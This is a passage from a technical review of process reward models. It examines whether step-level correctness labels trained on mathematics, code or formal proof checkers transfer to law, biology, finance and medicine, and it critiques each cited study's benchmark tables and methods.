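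CodeScaler, Zhu and colleagues' reward model for whole programs, also improved on mathematics after training on code. Its accuracy on the math part of RM-Bench, another test with pairs of responses, rose from 75.0% to 79.9%. This was a larger gain than on the code part, where accuracy rose from 73.6% to 76.9%. The training data consisted of 52,574 pairs of passing and failing programs, plus some programs that answered the wrong problem.

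Zhu and colleagues describe CodeScaler as trained only on code, but they started from Skywork-Reward-V2, a general reward model that already scored 75.0% on mathematics. It is fair to conclude that extra training on code improved a model that could already judge mathematics. Unlike Chen and colleagues' comparison, this one controls for the starting model. However, accuracy on ordinary chat responses also rose, from 80.6% to 83.0%, so the model may have become better at judging responses in general.

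### Learned selection in both directions

Toshniwal and colleagues tested transfer in both directions with the same 1.7-billion-parameter model. They used reinforcement learning to train one version on mathematics and another on code, rewarding the model for picking a correct solution from up to 16 candidates. The labels covered only whole solutions and came from answer checks in mathematics and unit tests in code.

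Unlike Chen and colleagues, they included a control by prompting the same model to choose without any selection training. The table shows how many points each kind of training added to that baseline. The math figures average three competition benchmarks, and the code figures are for LiveCodeBench.

| Model that wrote the solutions | Code score, math training | Code score, code training | Math score, code training | Math score, math training |
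|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | +1.73 | +2.12 | +4.72 | +13.89 |
| Qwen3-4B | +1.35 | +0.66 | +3.75 | +9.44 |
| Qwen3-8B | +0.77 | +0.95 | +1.67 | +7.50 |

Toshniwal and colleagues describe the transfer as asymmetric because math training helped with code, while code training gave limited improvements in mathematics. On code, math training achieved at least 80% of the gain from code training, and it did better than code training on solutions from the 4-billion-parameter model. On mathematics, code training achieved only 22% to 40% of the gain from math training.

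In absolute points, the pattern is reversed, and code training raised math scores more than math training raised code scores with all three generators. The gains on code are also close to the variation between runs, which reached 1.1 points, so the exact shares on code are not very reliable.

Code training may have transferred poorly because it didn't teach the selector much about choosing programs. With solutions from the 1.7-billion-parameter model, a perfect selector would have scored 45.6% on LiveCodeBench. The untrained selector scored 34.7% and the code-trained one 36.8%, so training closed about a fifth of the gap. On AIME 2024, math training closed about three-quarters of the equivalent gap. A code selector might transfer much better if it learned its own domain as well as the math selector did.

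## Do math step labels help in science and law?

Suppose an exam question describes a lawsuit in California over a written contract, and a model answers it like this.

1. The other side broke the contract in 2018.
2. The time limit for suing over a written contract is six years.
3. The claimant sued in 2023, so she is in time.

Line 2 is right in New York but wrong in California, where the limit is four years, so she is too late. A checker can't find the mistake from the other lines or by calculation, and has to know the statute or look it up. Line 3 is simple arithmetic and follows correctly from line 2.

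In school algebra, a careful reader can usually check a step from the page alone. In law, biology and medicine, whether a step is true often depends on an outside fact or on how a source is interpreted. A process reward model (PRM) trained on algebra may have learned to check whether a step follows from earlier ones, but the algebra labels can't have taught it the facts and sources that these other fields rely on. If it catches a mistake about those, the knowledge came from the language model it was built on.

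Some errors in these fields are about the facts of the case. *MedPRMBench* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a test of judging whether steps in medical reasoning are correct, gives an example in which the reasoning includes a made-up blood test result but still reaches the correct diagnosis. Each sentence sounds reasonable, so a reader can only catch the error by checking the patient's notes, which don't include the result.

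Developers of specialist PRMs have adapted their labelling to their fields. *Med-PRM* (Yun, Sohn and colleagues, 2025) presents a PRM for clinical reasoning in which each step is checked against material retrieved from established medical knowledge bases.

### Exams that are mostly mathematics

Lightman and colleagues ran the first test of a math PRM on science questions in 2023. They used recent Advanced Placement (AP) exams, taken by American high school students, and the AMC, a school mathematics competition. The exams were newer than the models' pre-training data, so the models couldn't have memorised the answers. Each reward model chose one of 100 solutions to each question.

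| Exam | Questions | ORM (%) | PRM (%) | Majority voting (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP Calculus | 45 | 68.9 | 86.7 | 80.0 |
| AP Chemistry | 60 | 68.9 | 80.0 | 71.7 |
| AP Physics | 45 | 77.8 | 86.7 | 82.2 |
| AMC 10 and 12 | 84 | 49.1 | 53.2 | 32.8 |
| All | 234 | 63.8 | 72.9 | 61.3 |

The PRM did best on every exam, but more than half of the questions are mathematics. It got about 27 more questions right than majority voting did, of which about 20 were in calculus or the AMC, five in chemistry and two in physics. Many AP science questions also require only a calculation once the student has picked the right formula. Lightman and colleagues claimed only that their PRM could tolerate "a modest amount of distribution shift", which fits these numbers.

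### Math PRMs on fourteen subjects

*VersaPRM* has a much broader test, which uses college-level multiple-choice questions in 14 subjects from MMLU-Pro. The team drew 150 questions per subject, then removed 23 duplicates from biology, 5 from law and 1 from philosophy. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote the solutions. Each PRM was used to choose an answer by weighted vote over 16 solutions per question, with each solution weighted by its lowest step score.

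The table shows majority voting's accuracy and how many percentage points each PRM added to it. Qwen-2.5-Math-PRM and LlamaPRM800K both learned from PRM800K's human labels, and Math-Shepherd learned from Monte Carlo labels. Qwen-2.5-Math-PRM predates the similarly named PRMs that Zhang and colleagues released. The last column is for the team's own PRM, which also learned from labels in all 14 subjects.

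| Subject | Majority voting (%) | Qwen-2.5-Math-PRM | Math-Shepherd | LlamaPRM800K | VersaPRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 62.40 | +4.80 | +1.73 | +3.00 | +6.47 |
| Physics | 58.53 | +2.94 | +3.34 | +2.94 | +6.34 |
| Chemistry | 58.67 | +2.00 | +1.46 | +1.80 | +7.46 |
| Computer science | 55.80 | +0.33 | +0.27 | +0.60 | +2.80 |
| Business | 61.34 | +1.68 | +0.87 | +1.28 | +3.16 |
| Biology | 75.38 | +0.31 | 0.00 | +1.00 | +4.62 |
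| Law | 35.93 | +0.35 | +1.31 | +0.97 | +7.93 |
| History | 49.20 | +0.20 | +0.67 | +0.67 | +1.47 |
| Philosophy | 44.83 | +0.34 | −0.13 | +0.47 | +4.30 |

The math PRMs helped most in mathematics and physics, a little in chemistry, and hardly at all in biology, law, history or philosophy. Business gained more than computer science, presumably because more business questions need a calculation.

Qwen-2.5-Math-PRM's gains in biology, law and philosophy each amount to half a question or less. (Fractions can arise because the scores appear to average several draws of 16 solutions from a pool of 128.) To judge whether such gains differ from zero, suppose that a PRM corrects b of majority voting's answers on n questions and spoils c. Then

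$$\text{gain} = \frac{b-c}{n} \qquad\qquad \text{standard error} \approx \frac{\sqrt{b+c}}{n}$$

The paper doesn't give b and c. If the PRM changed the result on 9 of 150 questions, the standard error would be 2 percentage points, and any gain below about 4 points could be chance. A math PRM's only clear gain would then be the 4.80 points in mathematics. The physics gains would be uncertain, although all three PRMs gained about 3 points there and Lightman and colleagues' PRM also gained slightly.

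A measured gain of 0.35 points in law doesn't rule out a true gain of 2 or 3 points. Pooling subjects reduces this uncertainty somewhat. Across the nine subjects furthest from mathematics, which have about 1,300 questions in total, Qwen-2.5-Math-PRM gained 0.40 points, or about five questions. A large benefit outside mathematics is therefore unlikely, at least in voting, but a small one is still possible.

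Best-of-N is a better test here than weighted voting, because even a useless PRM can match majority voting when it only weights votes. With best-of-N, the math PRMs did not beat majority voting, even in subjects close to mathematics.

The paper's abstract compares VersaPRM's gain of 7.9% in law with a gain of 1.3% for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM. In the paper's results, Math-Shepherd gains 1.31 points and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM gains 0.35, so the abstract's 1.3% seems to be Math-Shepherd's figure. VersaPRM's gain of 7.93 points amounts to 11 or 12 questions, which is unlikely to be chance unless VersaPRM changed the result on about a quarter of the law questions.

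### Adding labels from other subjects

To build VersaPRM, the team used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to generate 16 solutions to each of 5,750 other MMLU-Pro questions, and kept 84,098 solutions after filtering. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, then checked each solution for its first bad step and found one in 47,163 of them.

The judge followed a rubric adapted from PRM800K's instructions:

- A GOOD step is correct, easy to verify, appropriate and insightful.
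- An OK step is correct but adds little.
- A BAD step is incorrect, hard to verify, off-topic or leads nowhere.

GOOD and OK steps both count as correct in training. The judge also had the right answer, and under the rubric any step that contradicts that answer is BAD. The labels therefore reflect both whether a step is valid and whether it agrees with the right answer. The rubric also requires that a reader can confirm a step from common knowledge, a simple calculation or a quick reference, so in law a true statement about an obscure precedent could count as BAD.

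The team checked the labels by hand on 30 questions. It agreed with the judge on 83% of the solutions labelled correct and 70% of those labelled wrong, and estimated that about 75% of the whole dataset is labelled correctly. The 83% is based on only 30 solutions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 66% to 93%. Thirty questions across 14 subjects is also only about two per subject, so the check provides very little evidence about the labels for law.

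Without the rubric and the right answer, the judge's agreement with the team fell from 83% to 7% on the first group and from 70% to 62% on the second. The judge apparently began flagging errors in almost everything. Because the team removed both aids at once, we can't tell which one mattered more. If the answer mattered more, the method would work much less well on open legal or scientific questions, where nobody has an answer to give the judge.

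To test whether VersaPRM improved only by adapting to MMLU-Pro's questions and solution style, the team trained one PRM on just the math part of the new data and another on a random mix of the same size. The mixed version did better on the other subjects, so adapting to the format doesn't explain the whole gain. That version also did slightly better in math. The team suggests that training on other subjects may help with math, but both versions started from LlamaPRM800K, which had already been trained on PRM800K's math labels, so more math labels may have added little.

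A more direct test of the math labels' value comes from two PRMs that the team trained on the 14-subject data, one starting from LlamaPRM800K and the other from plain Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The first did better in math, but the two were about equal in other subjects. Training on PRM800K first therefore made little difference in those subjects once the PRM had labels from them.

The backbone mattered too. Starting from a PRM built on Qwen-2.5-Math gave worse results than starting from LlamaPRM800K, although both had learned from PRM800K. The team attributes this to Qwen-2.5-Math's specialisation in mathematics and lack of general knowledge. That makes sense for a step like line 2 in the lawsuit example, since a PRM can't detect a wrong time limit if its backbone never learned the right one.

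All of these comparisons use step labels. The team didn't train an ORM on the same solutions, so the gain in law isn't evidence that step labels in particular were necessary.

### Predicting what a gene does

Biology exam questions are very different from the ones researchers face. *DC-W2S* (Chan, Hajiramezanali and colleagues, 2026) addresses questions such as whether suppressing the gene ABCF1 in a line of liver cells changes the activity of another gene, ARCN1. Some questions are about whether there is a change, and others are about its direction. The answers come from laboratory experiments.

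Qwen3-4B generated 351,000 solutions for training. Expert labels would have cost too much, so the team had a larger Qwen3 model judge each step under three prompts and also obtained Monte Carlo labels from three smaller models. A majority vote across these labels decided each step's final label.

The paper's main idea is a way to find the most trustworthy labels. One score measures how much the labellers agree:

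$$\text{agreement} = 1 - \mathrm{Var}(\ell_1, \dots, \ell_M)$$

Here each $\ell$ is one labeller's verdict, 0 or 1. If five of six labellers agree, the variance is 0.14 and the score is 0.86. A second score averages the agreement over the 20 most similar steps in the dataset. Training on only the labels that scored well on both measures, about 62% of the total, gave nearly the same results as training on all of them.

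Chan and colleagues compared their PRM with two math PRMs and VersaPRM. Each picked the best of eight solutions. The table shows F1 scores averaged over four cell lines.

| Method | Is there a change? | Which direction? | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority voting | 42.1 | 73.4 | 57.8 |
| Llama-PRM800K | 46.4 | 70.7 | 58.6 |
| Qwen-PRM800K | 43.6 | 73.2 | 58.4 |
| VersaPRM | 45.5 | 68.8 | 57.2 |
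| Chan and colleagues' PRM | 58.8 | 78.2 | 68.5 |

On average, the math PRMs barely beat majority voting. Llama-PRM800K's average combines a gain of about 4 points on the first kind of question with a loss of nearly 3 on the second, and both appear in every cell line. A better ability to judge reasoning would not easily explain this split, because the two tasks are so closely related.

VersaPRM did slightly worse than majority voting, even though its training data included biology. Labels for one kind of biology question don't necessarily help with another, so "biology" may be too broad a category for discussing transfer.

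The new PRM's lead of about 10 points is large, but it learned from the same kind of question. One of the four cell lines, RPE1, was absent from its training. There it scored 64.0 and the best math PRM 57.6, so its lead was smaller but still clear. (The text of the paper gives 68.5 as the RPE1 score, but that number is the average over all four.)

The PRM may also have learned which genes tend to respond to which others, without getting much better at judging steps. Its labels came from judges that saw the right answer and from continuations that reached it, and no expert checked its ratings of individual steps. A harder test, linking genetic variants to diseases, suggests that much of its skill is specific to the original task. On that test, it chose the right answer 83.4% of the time, compared with 82.8% for majority voting, although 95.9% of the questions had at least one correct candidate.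 A version trained on 100,000 selected solutions reached 84.5%.

### Choosing training data in finance

The results in finance are more favourable to math PRMs. In *Fin-PRM*, Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained a PRM on 3,000 solutions to questions from CFLUE, a Chinese finance benchmark. They argue that general PRMs struggle with finance because so many steps depend on facts.

One test in the Fin-PRM paper compared ways of selecting solutions for fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter model. The model scored 45.3% on CFLUE without fine-tuning and 43.8% after training on randomly selected solutions. Training on solutions selected with a math PRM raised its score to 56.5%, or 57.1% with a larger math PRM, and selecting them with Fin-PRM raised it to 58.2%.

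The smaller math PRM thus achieved 88% of Fin-PRM's gain over random selection, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that math PRMs struggle in finance. But much of that gain may be possible without a PRM. The comparison doesn't include solutions chosen only for their correct final answers, or solutions chosen by a language model without step training.

Fin-PRM's small lead may also reflect its labels, which check facts less strictly than they appear to. Each step gets three scores between 0 and 1:

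- the share of eight continuations that reach the right answer
- a language model's rating of the step's logic
- an accuracy score, half for correct procedure and half for agreement with a financial knowledge base and an expert's analysis

The combined score is

$$r = \sum_k \frac{e^{r_k}}{\sum_j e^{r_j}}\, r_k$$

and a step counts as correct if r is above 0.5. This formula gives the highest score the most weight. Suppose a step scores 0.75 and 0.8 on the first two measures but fails both accuracy checks and scores 0 on the third. Its combined score is 0.63, so it counts as correct. In the lawsuit example, a fluent argument with the wrong time limit could pass in the same way.

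### Clinical errors

*MedPRMBench* directly tests judgments of whether each step is correct, using 6,500 medical questions, each with a correct and a flawed solution. Language models inserted the errors, and 86 physicians reviewed the results.

Before testing math PRMs on medicine, Zheng and colleagues checked whether each one came close to its published scores on ProcessBench. Three of the six failed, perhaps because of differences in formatting, and the team left out the medical results for those three. The next table shows the other three and a PRM that the team trained on 6,870 similar medical questions. "Flagged" means the PRM gave a step less than a 50% chance of being correct.

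| PRM | Step labels | ProcessBench F1 | Wrong clinical steps flagged (%) | Correct clinical steps flagged (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | Mathematics | 73.1 | 31.7 | 5.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K | Mathematics | 56.4 | 4.7 | 0.3 |
| RLHFlow-Llama3.1-8B-PRM | Mathematics | 28.6 | 5.5 | 5.3 |
| The team's PRM (Qwen3-8B) | Medicine | 55.3 | 75.7 | 4.8 |

Zheng and colleagues correctly conclude that math PRMs miss most clinical errors, but the last column shows that the three math PRMs failed in different ways. RLHFlow's PRM flagged wrong and correct steps about equally often, so its flags were nearly useless. The PRM800K model rarely flagged anything, but it flagged wrong steps about 15 times as often as correct ones. It could therefore distinguish some wrong steps from correct ones, and a stricter cutoff might have caught many more errors.

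Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, which Zhang and colleagues released, found nearly a third of the errors and raised about as many false alarms as Yun and colleagues' medical PRM. The medical PRM caught 83.8% of the errors but also flagged many correct steps. The overall score averages F1 on wrong steps and F1 on correct ones. The math PRM scored 62.7 and the medical PRM 56.1. GPT-5.4, prompted to judge the steps with no PRM training, scored 75.4, and the team's own PRM scored 86.6.

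Some clinical errors, such as leaving out a safety check or considering too few possible diagnoses, have no obvious equivalent in algebra. Even the team's PRM often missed errors of omission. It caught 97.5% of altered numbers, but only 68.8% of missed safety checks and 53.4% of missing prerequisites. It also caught only 67.2% of steps where someone had replaced a medical fact with a false one.

Training examples of the specific error seem to matter a good deal. When the team removed all training questions with a missed safety check, the share of those errors the PRM caught was 20 percentage points lower than when the team removed the same number of similar questions without selecting for that error. Math labels include no such examples.

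The medical labels have limits too. In a sample of 5,763 steps, two physicians independently agreed on 84.7% of the verdicts. The kappa statistic, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.69. The team also accepted a physician's correction only if at least two of three language models supported it, and dropped 1,600 candidate questions on that basis. The remaining errors are therefore likely to be ones that are easier for models to detect.

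VersaPRM reports gains of less than a point for a math PRM in biology and law, but this is weak evidence that the PRM can't judge steps there. The medical PRM could spot three-quarters of the wrong steps on the benchmark, yet using it to weight votes among 64 answers to medical exam questions improved on majority voting by only 0.24 to 1.10 points. Best-of-N did worse than majority voting in five of six tests.

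Transfer from medicine to mathematics appears much better, but much of it must depend on abilities the base model already had. The medical PRM, trained from Qwen3-8B, scored 55.3 on ProcessBench without any math step labels, about the same as the PRM800K model. When Zheng and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the same medical labels, it did slightly better than Qwen3-8B on medicine (87.2 against 86.6) but scored only 25.2 on ProcessBench. They call the transfer asymmetric, but the two stronger math PRMs come from a model specialised in mathematics, while Qwen3-8B is a newer general model. Training Qwen3-8B on PRM800K and testing it on the clinical steps would give a fairer comparison in the other direction.

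## Do machine-checked steps help judge reasoning in prose?

Physicians disagree about which clinical steps are sound, and a PRM trained on a language model's labels inherits that model's systematic errors. A formal checker avoids both problems because it labels formal steps exactly, and it can label tens of thousands of them in a few hours. But where every step is formal, the checker already catches the invalid ones, so its labels are worth collecting mainly if a PRM trained on them can also judge ordinary prose.

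### Checking one step at a time

The most direct test comes from Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Step-Level Reasoning Verifiers with Formal Verification Tools*. In their method, FoVer, a language model writes a formal solution and a checker rules on each step separately. For logic puzzles the checker is Z3, a program that works out whether a set of logical statements can all be true together. A step from premises Γ to a conclusion φ is valid exactly when

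$$\Gamma \cup \{\neg\varphi\} \ \text{is unsatisfiable}$$

In the paper's example, the premises are A → B, B → C and A. Step 1 derives B from A → B and A. Z3 adds "not B" and finds a contradiction, so the step passes. The contradiction arises because A and A → B force B to be true. Step 2 derives C from B and A → B. Z3 finds no contradiction with "not C", since A and B can be true while C is false, so the step fails.

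C does follow from the three original premises. Step 2 fails only because it cites A → B instead of B → C. The model makes the same kind of mistake in one of the training puzzles, where it derives "not B" from a fact about a different predicate, BA, although another listed fact includes "not B". A PRM trained on such labels has to check whether the cited reasons support the conclusion, even when the conclusion is true.

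For proofs, FoVer checks each step with Isabelle, a proof assistant like Lean. Isabelle normally stops at the first error, so FoVer runs it once per step, each time replacing every other step with `sorry`, a placeholder that Isabelle accepts without proof. A step that follows correctly from an earlier mistake therefore passes, whereas Uesato and colleagues' annotators would have marked it wrong.

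Checking each step separately can miss a circular argument. Suppose the premises are B, B → C and C → A, and the task is to prove A. A solver could derive C, assume A, and then conclude A. Each step is fine by itself, but the solver has assumed the conclusion. Kamoi and colleagues left out puzzles that need assumptions, including proofs by contradiction, and suggest adding a check of the whole solution to cover them.

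The proofs are of grade-school word problems rewritten as Isabelle theorems, and the rewriting can go badly wrong. One theorem calculates Simon's age by adding 2010 − 2022 + 2005 to 57. Subtraction on Isabelle's natural numbers stops at zero, as it does in Lean, so the total is 2,062, but the theorem gives his age as 50. The step labels are still right about the formal steps. For example, Isabelle rejects the step that replaces the expression with 83.

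The training set has 40,000 steps, half of them wrong, split evenly between logic and proofs. Training an 8-billion-parameter PRM on it takes about an hour on four GPUs.

### Better at finding errors, barely better at choosing answers

Kamoi and colleagues compared each PRM with its backbone, which they prompted to answer "correct" or "incorrect" after each step. On ProcessBench they measured AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct step gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 50 and perfect separation gives 100. The table shows the average results from the paper's 2026 revision.

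| Backbone | ProcessBench AUROC, untrained | ProcessBench AUROC, FoVer | Best-of-7 on math, untrained (%) | Best-of-7 on math, FoVer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.4 | 77.3 | 53.0 | 54.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 75.9 | 85.8 | 64.8 | 66.2 |

A gain of about 10 points in spotting errors led to a gain of less than 2 points in choosing answers. Several things could cause this difference, even if the PRM is as good at spotting errors as its AUROC indicates.

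On most problems, a PRM's choice can't affect accuracy because the candidate solutions are all right or all wrong. Suppose, with invented numbers, that all seven candidates are right on 45 problems out of 100, all are wrong on 35, and 20 have a mixture. A PRM that picks a correct candidate on 12 of the mixed problems instead of 10 raises accuracy from 55% to 57%, although it has become noticeably better on the only problems where its choice matters.

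AUROC also compares steps from different problems, so a PRM can raise its AUROC by giving lower scores to every step in hard problems, where errors are more common. That doesn't help best-of-7, because all seven candidates answer the same problem.

Best-of-7 counts a flawed solution as a success if its final answer is correct. Kamoi and colleagues read cases where FoVer chose a wrong answer and the untrained model chose a correct one. On most tasks, FoVer's step scores were worse than the untrained model's in fewer than 20% of these cases. In many of the others, the untrained model had picked a solution that reached the correct answer by chance, through wrong steps.

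### A sense of inference, or practice with the format?

ProcessBench covers mathematics, and half of FoVer's training steps come from grade-school mathematics, so the PRM's results may just reflect training on related material. The 2025 version of the paper includes an ablation that trains on logic and proofs separately. The table shows average AUROC on ProcessBench (the figures differ slightly from those in the revision).

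| Training data | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66.5 | 75.6 |
| Logic puzzles only | 79.2 | 83.5 |
| Proofs only | 83.5 | 86.9 |
| Both | 75.9 | 87.6 |

Logic puzzles alone raised AUROC by 12.7 and 7.9 points, and they contain no arithmetic or word problems. Grade-school content therefore can't explain most of the gain. It may explain why proofs did better still, since their lead over logic puzzles was largest on GSM8K, the grade-school part of ProcessBench, with both backbones. (Llama did worse with both kinds of data than with either alone, which Kamoi and colleagues call counterintuitive and attribute to unstable training.)

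The format is harder to rule out. The untrained backbones had to give a one-word verdict after each step, without reasoning, in a layout they had been shown only in the instructions. In this set-up, the untrained Qwen 2.5 72B averaged about 83, and the trained 7-billion-parameter model averaged 87.6. It seems unlikely that 40,000 easy steps made the small model better at judging Olympiad mathematics than a model ten times its size. More likely, the format kept the untrained models' scores below their actual ability.

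Training might raise a PRM's AUROC by making it less prone to repeating the word "correct", without teaching it any logic. At test time, the input has that word after every earlier step, regardless of how the PRM scored it. An untrained model may tend to repeat the word, which would make its scores drift upwards through a solution. This drift would lower AUROC because ProcessBench scoring stops at the first error, so the wrong step is always the last one scored. To measure this effect, someone could train a PRM in the same format on trivial errors, such as misspelled words, and see how far its AUROC rises.

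### Outside mathematics

If FoVer taught models to judge inferences, it should help most on tasks about what follows from what. The 2025 version tested this on 12 benchmarks by choosing among five answers to each question. The benchmarks included logic problems in English (FOLIO and LogicNLI) and natural language inference, or NLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another (ANLI and HANS). They also included the non-mathematics questions from MMLU-Pro and three puzzle tasks from BIG-Bench Hard (BBH).

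The next table shows the average accuracy within each group. The math PRM in the Llama rows is RLHFlow's, trained on DeepSeek solutions, and the one in the Qwen rows is the PRM released by Zhang and colleagues.

| Backbone | Tests | Random choice | Untrained | Math PRM | FoVer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | Mathematics | 45.2 | 49.4 | 52.6 | 49.8 |
| Llama | Logic | 46.8 | 48.2 | 50.1 | 54.4 |
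| Llama | NLI | 52.6 | 50.4 | 52.6 | 55.8 |
| Llama | MMLU-Pro | 54.0 | 56.4 | 57.2 | 57.2 |
| Llama | BBH | 69.7 | 73.3 | 76.4 | 76.4 |
| Qwen | Mathematics | 59.9 | 61.6 | 65.5 | 63.7 |
| Qwen | Logic | 56.9 | 54.5 | 57.2 | 57.2 |
| Qwen | NLI | 59.2 | 58.4 | 56.4 | 58.8 |
| Qwen | MMLU-Pro | 56.4 | 58.8 | 58.4 | 60.8 |
| Qwen | BBH | 67.1 | 69.3 | 68.7 | 70.8 |

Kamoi and colleagues conclude that FoVer generalises across tasks and often beats math PRMs outside mathematics. Over the eight non-mathematical tests, it led the math PRM by a little under 2 points with each backbone.

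The Llama results fit the idea of a sense of inference quite well. On the four logic and NLI tests, FoVer averaged 55.1%, compared with 49.3% for the untrained model and 49.7% for picking an answer at random. With Qwen, FoVer and random picking both averaged 58.0% on the same tests, so training only raised the model from below chance to chance level. The Qwen gain on MMLU-Pro is five questions out of 250. The table also omits majority voting, which matched or beat many PRMs in the experiments on science and law.

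An MMLU-Pro question about what the philosopher Nagel means by absolutism illustrates what FoVer might carry over to prose. One solution explains that absolutism treats murder as always wrong, then concludes that we should "never prevent murder". The untrained Llama model scored this step 0.99, and FoVer's PRM scored it 0.47. A reader who knows nothing about Nagel can see that the conclusion doesn't follow. FoVer has no training data that would help it catch a wrong time limit in a contract case, where every inference is sound but the fact is false.

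### Lean labels on written proofs

FoVer trains its PRMs without prose, while *LeanPRM* attaches machine-made labels to prose. A language model writes each step of a proof in English next to the Lean code for the same step, without any feedback from Lean. Lean then checks the code, and the result becomes the label for the English sentence. The verifier trains only on the English. The dataset has 10,634 proofs and about 152,000 labelled steps.

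For this comparison, the team trained two verifiers from Qwen3-4B with the same recipe, output format and number of updates, one on Lean labels and one on PRM800K's human labels. FoVer lacks this control. Each benchmark has its own metric, so only figures in the same row are comparable.

| Benchmark | Untrained | PRM800K labels | Lean labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeanPRM-Bench | 48.2 | 60.3 | 74.7 |
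| Hard2Verify | 37.1 | 63.1 | 72.8 |
| ProcessBench | 74.3 | 83.0 | 74.9 |
| PRMBench | 42.5 | 43.3 | 47.4 |
| IMO-GradingBench | 53.8 | 57.0 | 66.4 |

Practice with the format can't explain the Lean-trained verifier's lead, because the PRM800K verifier had the same practice. Extra mathematical training doesn't explain it either, because a third model, trained to solve problems instead of checking them, did no better than the untrained one. LeanPRM-Bench uses the same labelling rule as the training data, so the results on Hard2Verify and IMO-GradingBench are more convincing. When the verifiers chose among proofs for International Mathematical Olympiad-level problems, the Lean-trained one chose better as the number of candidates grew, while the PRM800K verifier stayed close to chance.

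But the two datasets also differ in content. PRM800K contains solutions to problems with a short final answer, and *LeanPRM* contains proofs, so the verifier may judge proofs better because it trained on proofs. Training a verifier on the same 10,634 proofs, labeled by a language model without Lean, would show whether Lean's labels also contribute.

The labels are also much less exact than one might expect from Lean, because the code can fail even when the English sentence beside it is sound. The team had Claude Opus 5 review flagged steps without seeing the labels. It judged the mathematics to be mostly sound where the pipeline had classed the failure as a problem with the Lean code, so the team removed those proofs. In the two largest classes of supposed mathematical error, which stayed in the data, Opus 5 judged 26 of 60 flagged steps to be sound.

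### Rewarding steps that a prover can check

A prover can also supply the reward while a model learns to reason, with no PRM in between. PRoSFI, a method from Chen and colleagues at Peking University and ByteDance, does this for logic puzzles in English. The model reasons in prose, then lists its steps in a structured form. Each entry has the conclusion in formal notation, the premises or earlier steps it depends on, and the rule it applies. A prover checks every entry. The reward is

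- 1 if the answer is right and every step passes
- 0.3 if the answer is right but some step fails
- 0.1 if the answer is wrong but the format is valid
- 0 otherwise.

The team trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 769 puzzles from the ProverQA dataset and compared PRoSFI with a reward for the answer alone. "Sound" means the answer was right and GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model used as a judge, found no flaw in the reasoning.

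| Test | Right answers, answer reward (%) | Right answers, PRoSFI (%) | Sound, answer reward (%) | Sound, PRoSFI (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProverQA, hard | 91.3 | 93.0 | 22.0 | 76.1 |
| ProverQA, extra hard | 87.0 | 91.9 | 11.9 | 56.1 |
| Knights and Knaves, 8 people | 94.3 | 97.4 | 47.9 | 80.9 |

The reasoning improved greatly on the hard puzzles, though the answers hardly changed. This is strong evidence that checking formal steps can improve the reasoning in the prose next to them, at least on puzzles of this kind. The size of the improvement is less certain because the team checked the judge by hand on only ten outputs per method. They found invalid deductions in five of PRoSFI's ten.

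PRoSFI gives no credit for individual steps, so it doesn't show that such credit matters. A solution with one failed step earns the same 0.3 as one in which every step failed. In effect, the prover makes the test of the whole solution stricter.

Requiring complete Lean proofs instead of the structured list worked much less well. According to the paper, this lowered both accuracy and soundness compared with the answer reward, but its results show a decline only on the extra-hard puzzles. On the hard puzzles, soundness rose from 22.0% to 33.1%.

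Some errors that PRoSFI penalises wouldn't count as errors in other domains. In one puzzle, a model trained on answers alone inferred that Alvaro overcame the challenge because he faced adversity and either stayed motivated or pursued his goals. That is a guess, and a grader of logic puzzles should reject it. But doctors and lawyers often have to draw probable conclusions from incomplete evidence, so a model trained to reject every step that isn't a deduction would judge their work poorly.

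Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reward separate parts of a response in *VeriLogic*. Their model argues in turn that a claim is true, that it is false, and that the premises don't settle it. Lean checks any proof in the first two arguments, and each argument's reward applies only to its own text. The final system can also try up to three times to repair a failed proof using Lean's error messages. With Qwen3-8B, it averaged 96.5% on six logic benchmarks.

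The ablation gives a clearer idea of where that accuracy comes from.

| Set-up | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Problems not translated into Lean | 80.7 |
| Problems translated into Lean | 90.0 |
| Translated, training with random rewards | 91.9 |
| Translated, training with answer and format rewards | 92.7 |
| Translated, training with argument rewards added | 93.7 |
| Full system, with repair at test time | 96.5 |

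Most of the improvement came from translating the problem. Random rewards produced more than two-thirds of the gain from rewarding answers and format, and the separate rewards for each argument added only 1 point. It still mattered which argument received which reward, since swapping the rewards for the "true" and "false" arguments lowered accuracy to 72.8%.

Neither result is much evidence about prose that is hard to translate into formal statements. PRoSFI's puzzles come with formal versions of their premises, and *VeriLogic* kept a test problem only if Lean accepted its translation and, for true or false claims, also accepted a proof. In *VeriLogic*, Lean checks only the proofs, so the English around them can still contain errors.

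### From prose to formal proof

The reverse test would use a PRM trained on prose, such as PRM800K's solutions, to guide a search for Lean proofs. No such experiment seems to have been published. Kim and Yun, who rewarded tactics that Lean accepted, say they couldn't compare their method with a learned PRM because they knew of no step-labelled dataset for formal proofs. FoVer's data already included 20,000 labelled steps from Isabelle proofs, but those cover grade-school problems and wouldn't have been much use for competition theorems.

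Transfer in this direction may be poor for several reasons. *Expected Value Alignment for Generative Reward Modeling in Formal Mathematics Verification* (2026), a paper on PRMs for Lean, points out that a step can be true in isolation but unusable for the current goal, for example because it mentions an object the proof hasn't introduced. A short tactic can also be valid while explaining almost nothing, and a PRM that had learned to favor clear explanations could score it too low. Human labels also mark validity, which Lean already checks, instead of provability, which a search has to estimate.

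The experiment would take few resources. It needs an existing prover, a math PRM to score each candidate tactic along with the current goals, and the PRM's untrained backbone to do the same scoring as a control. Comparing a PRM trained on human labels with one trained on Monte Carlo labels would also show which kind of label works better for proof search.

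## Do step labels from many domains beat whole-answer verdicts?

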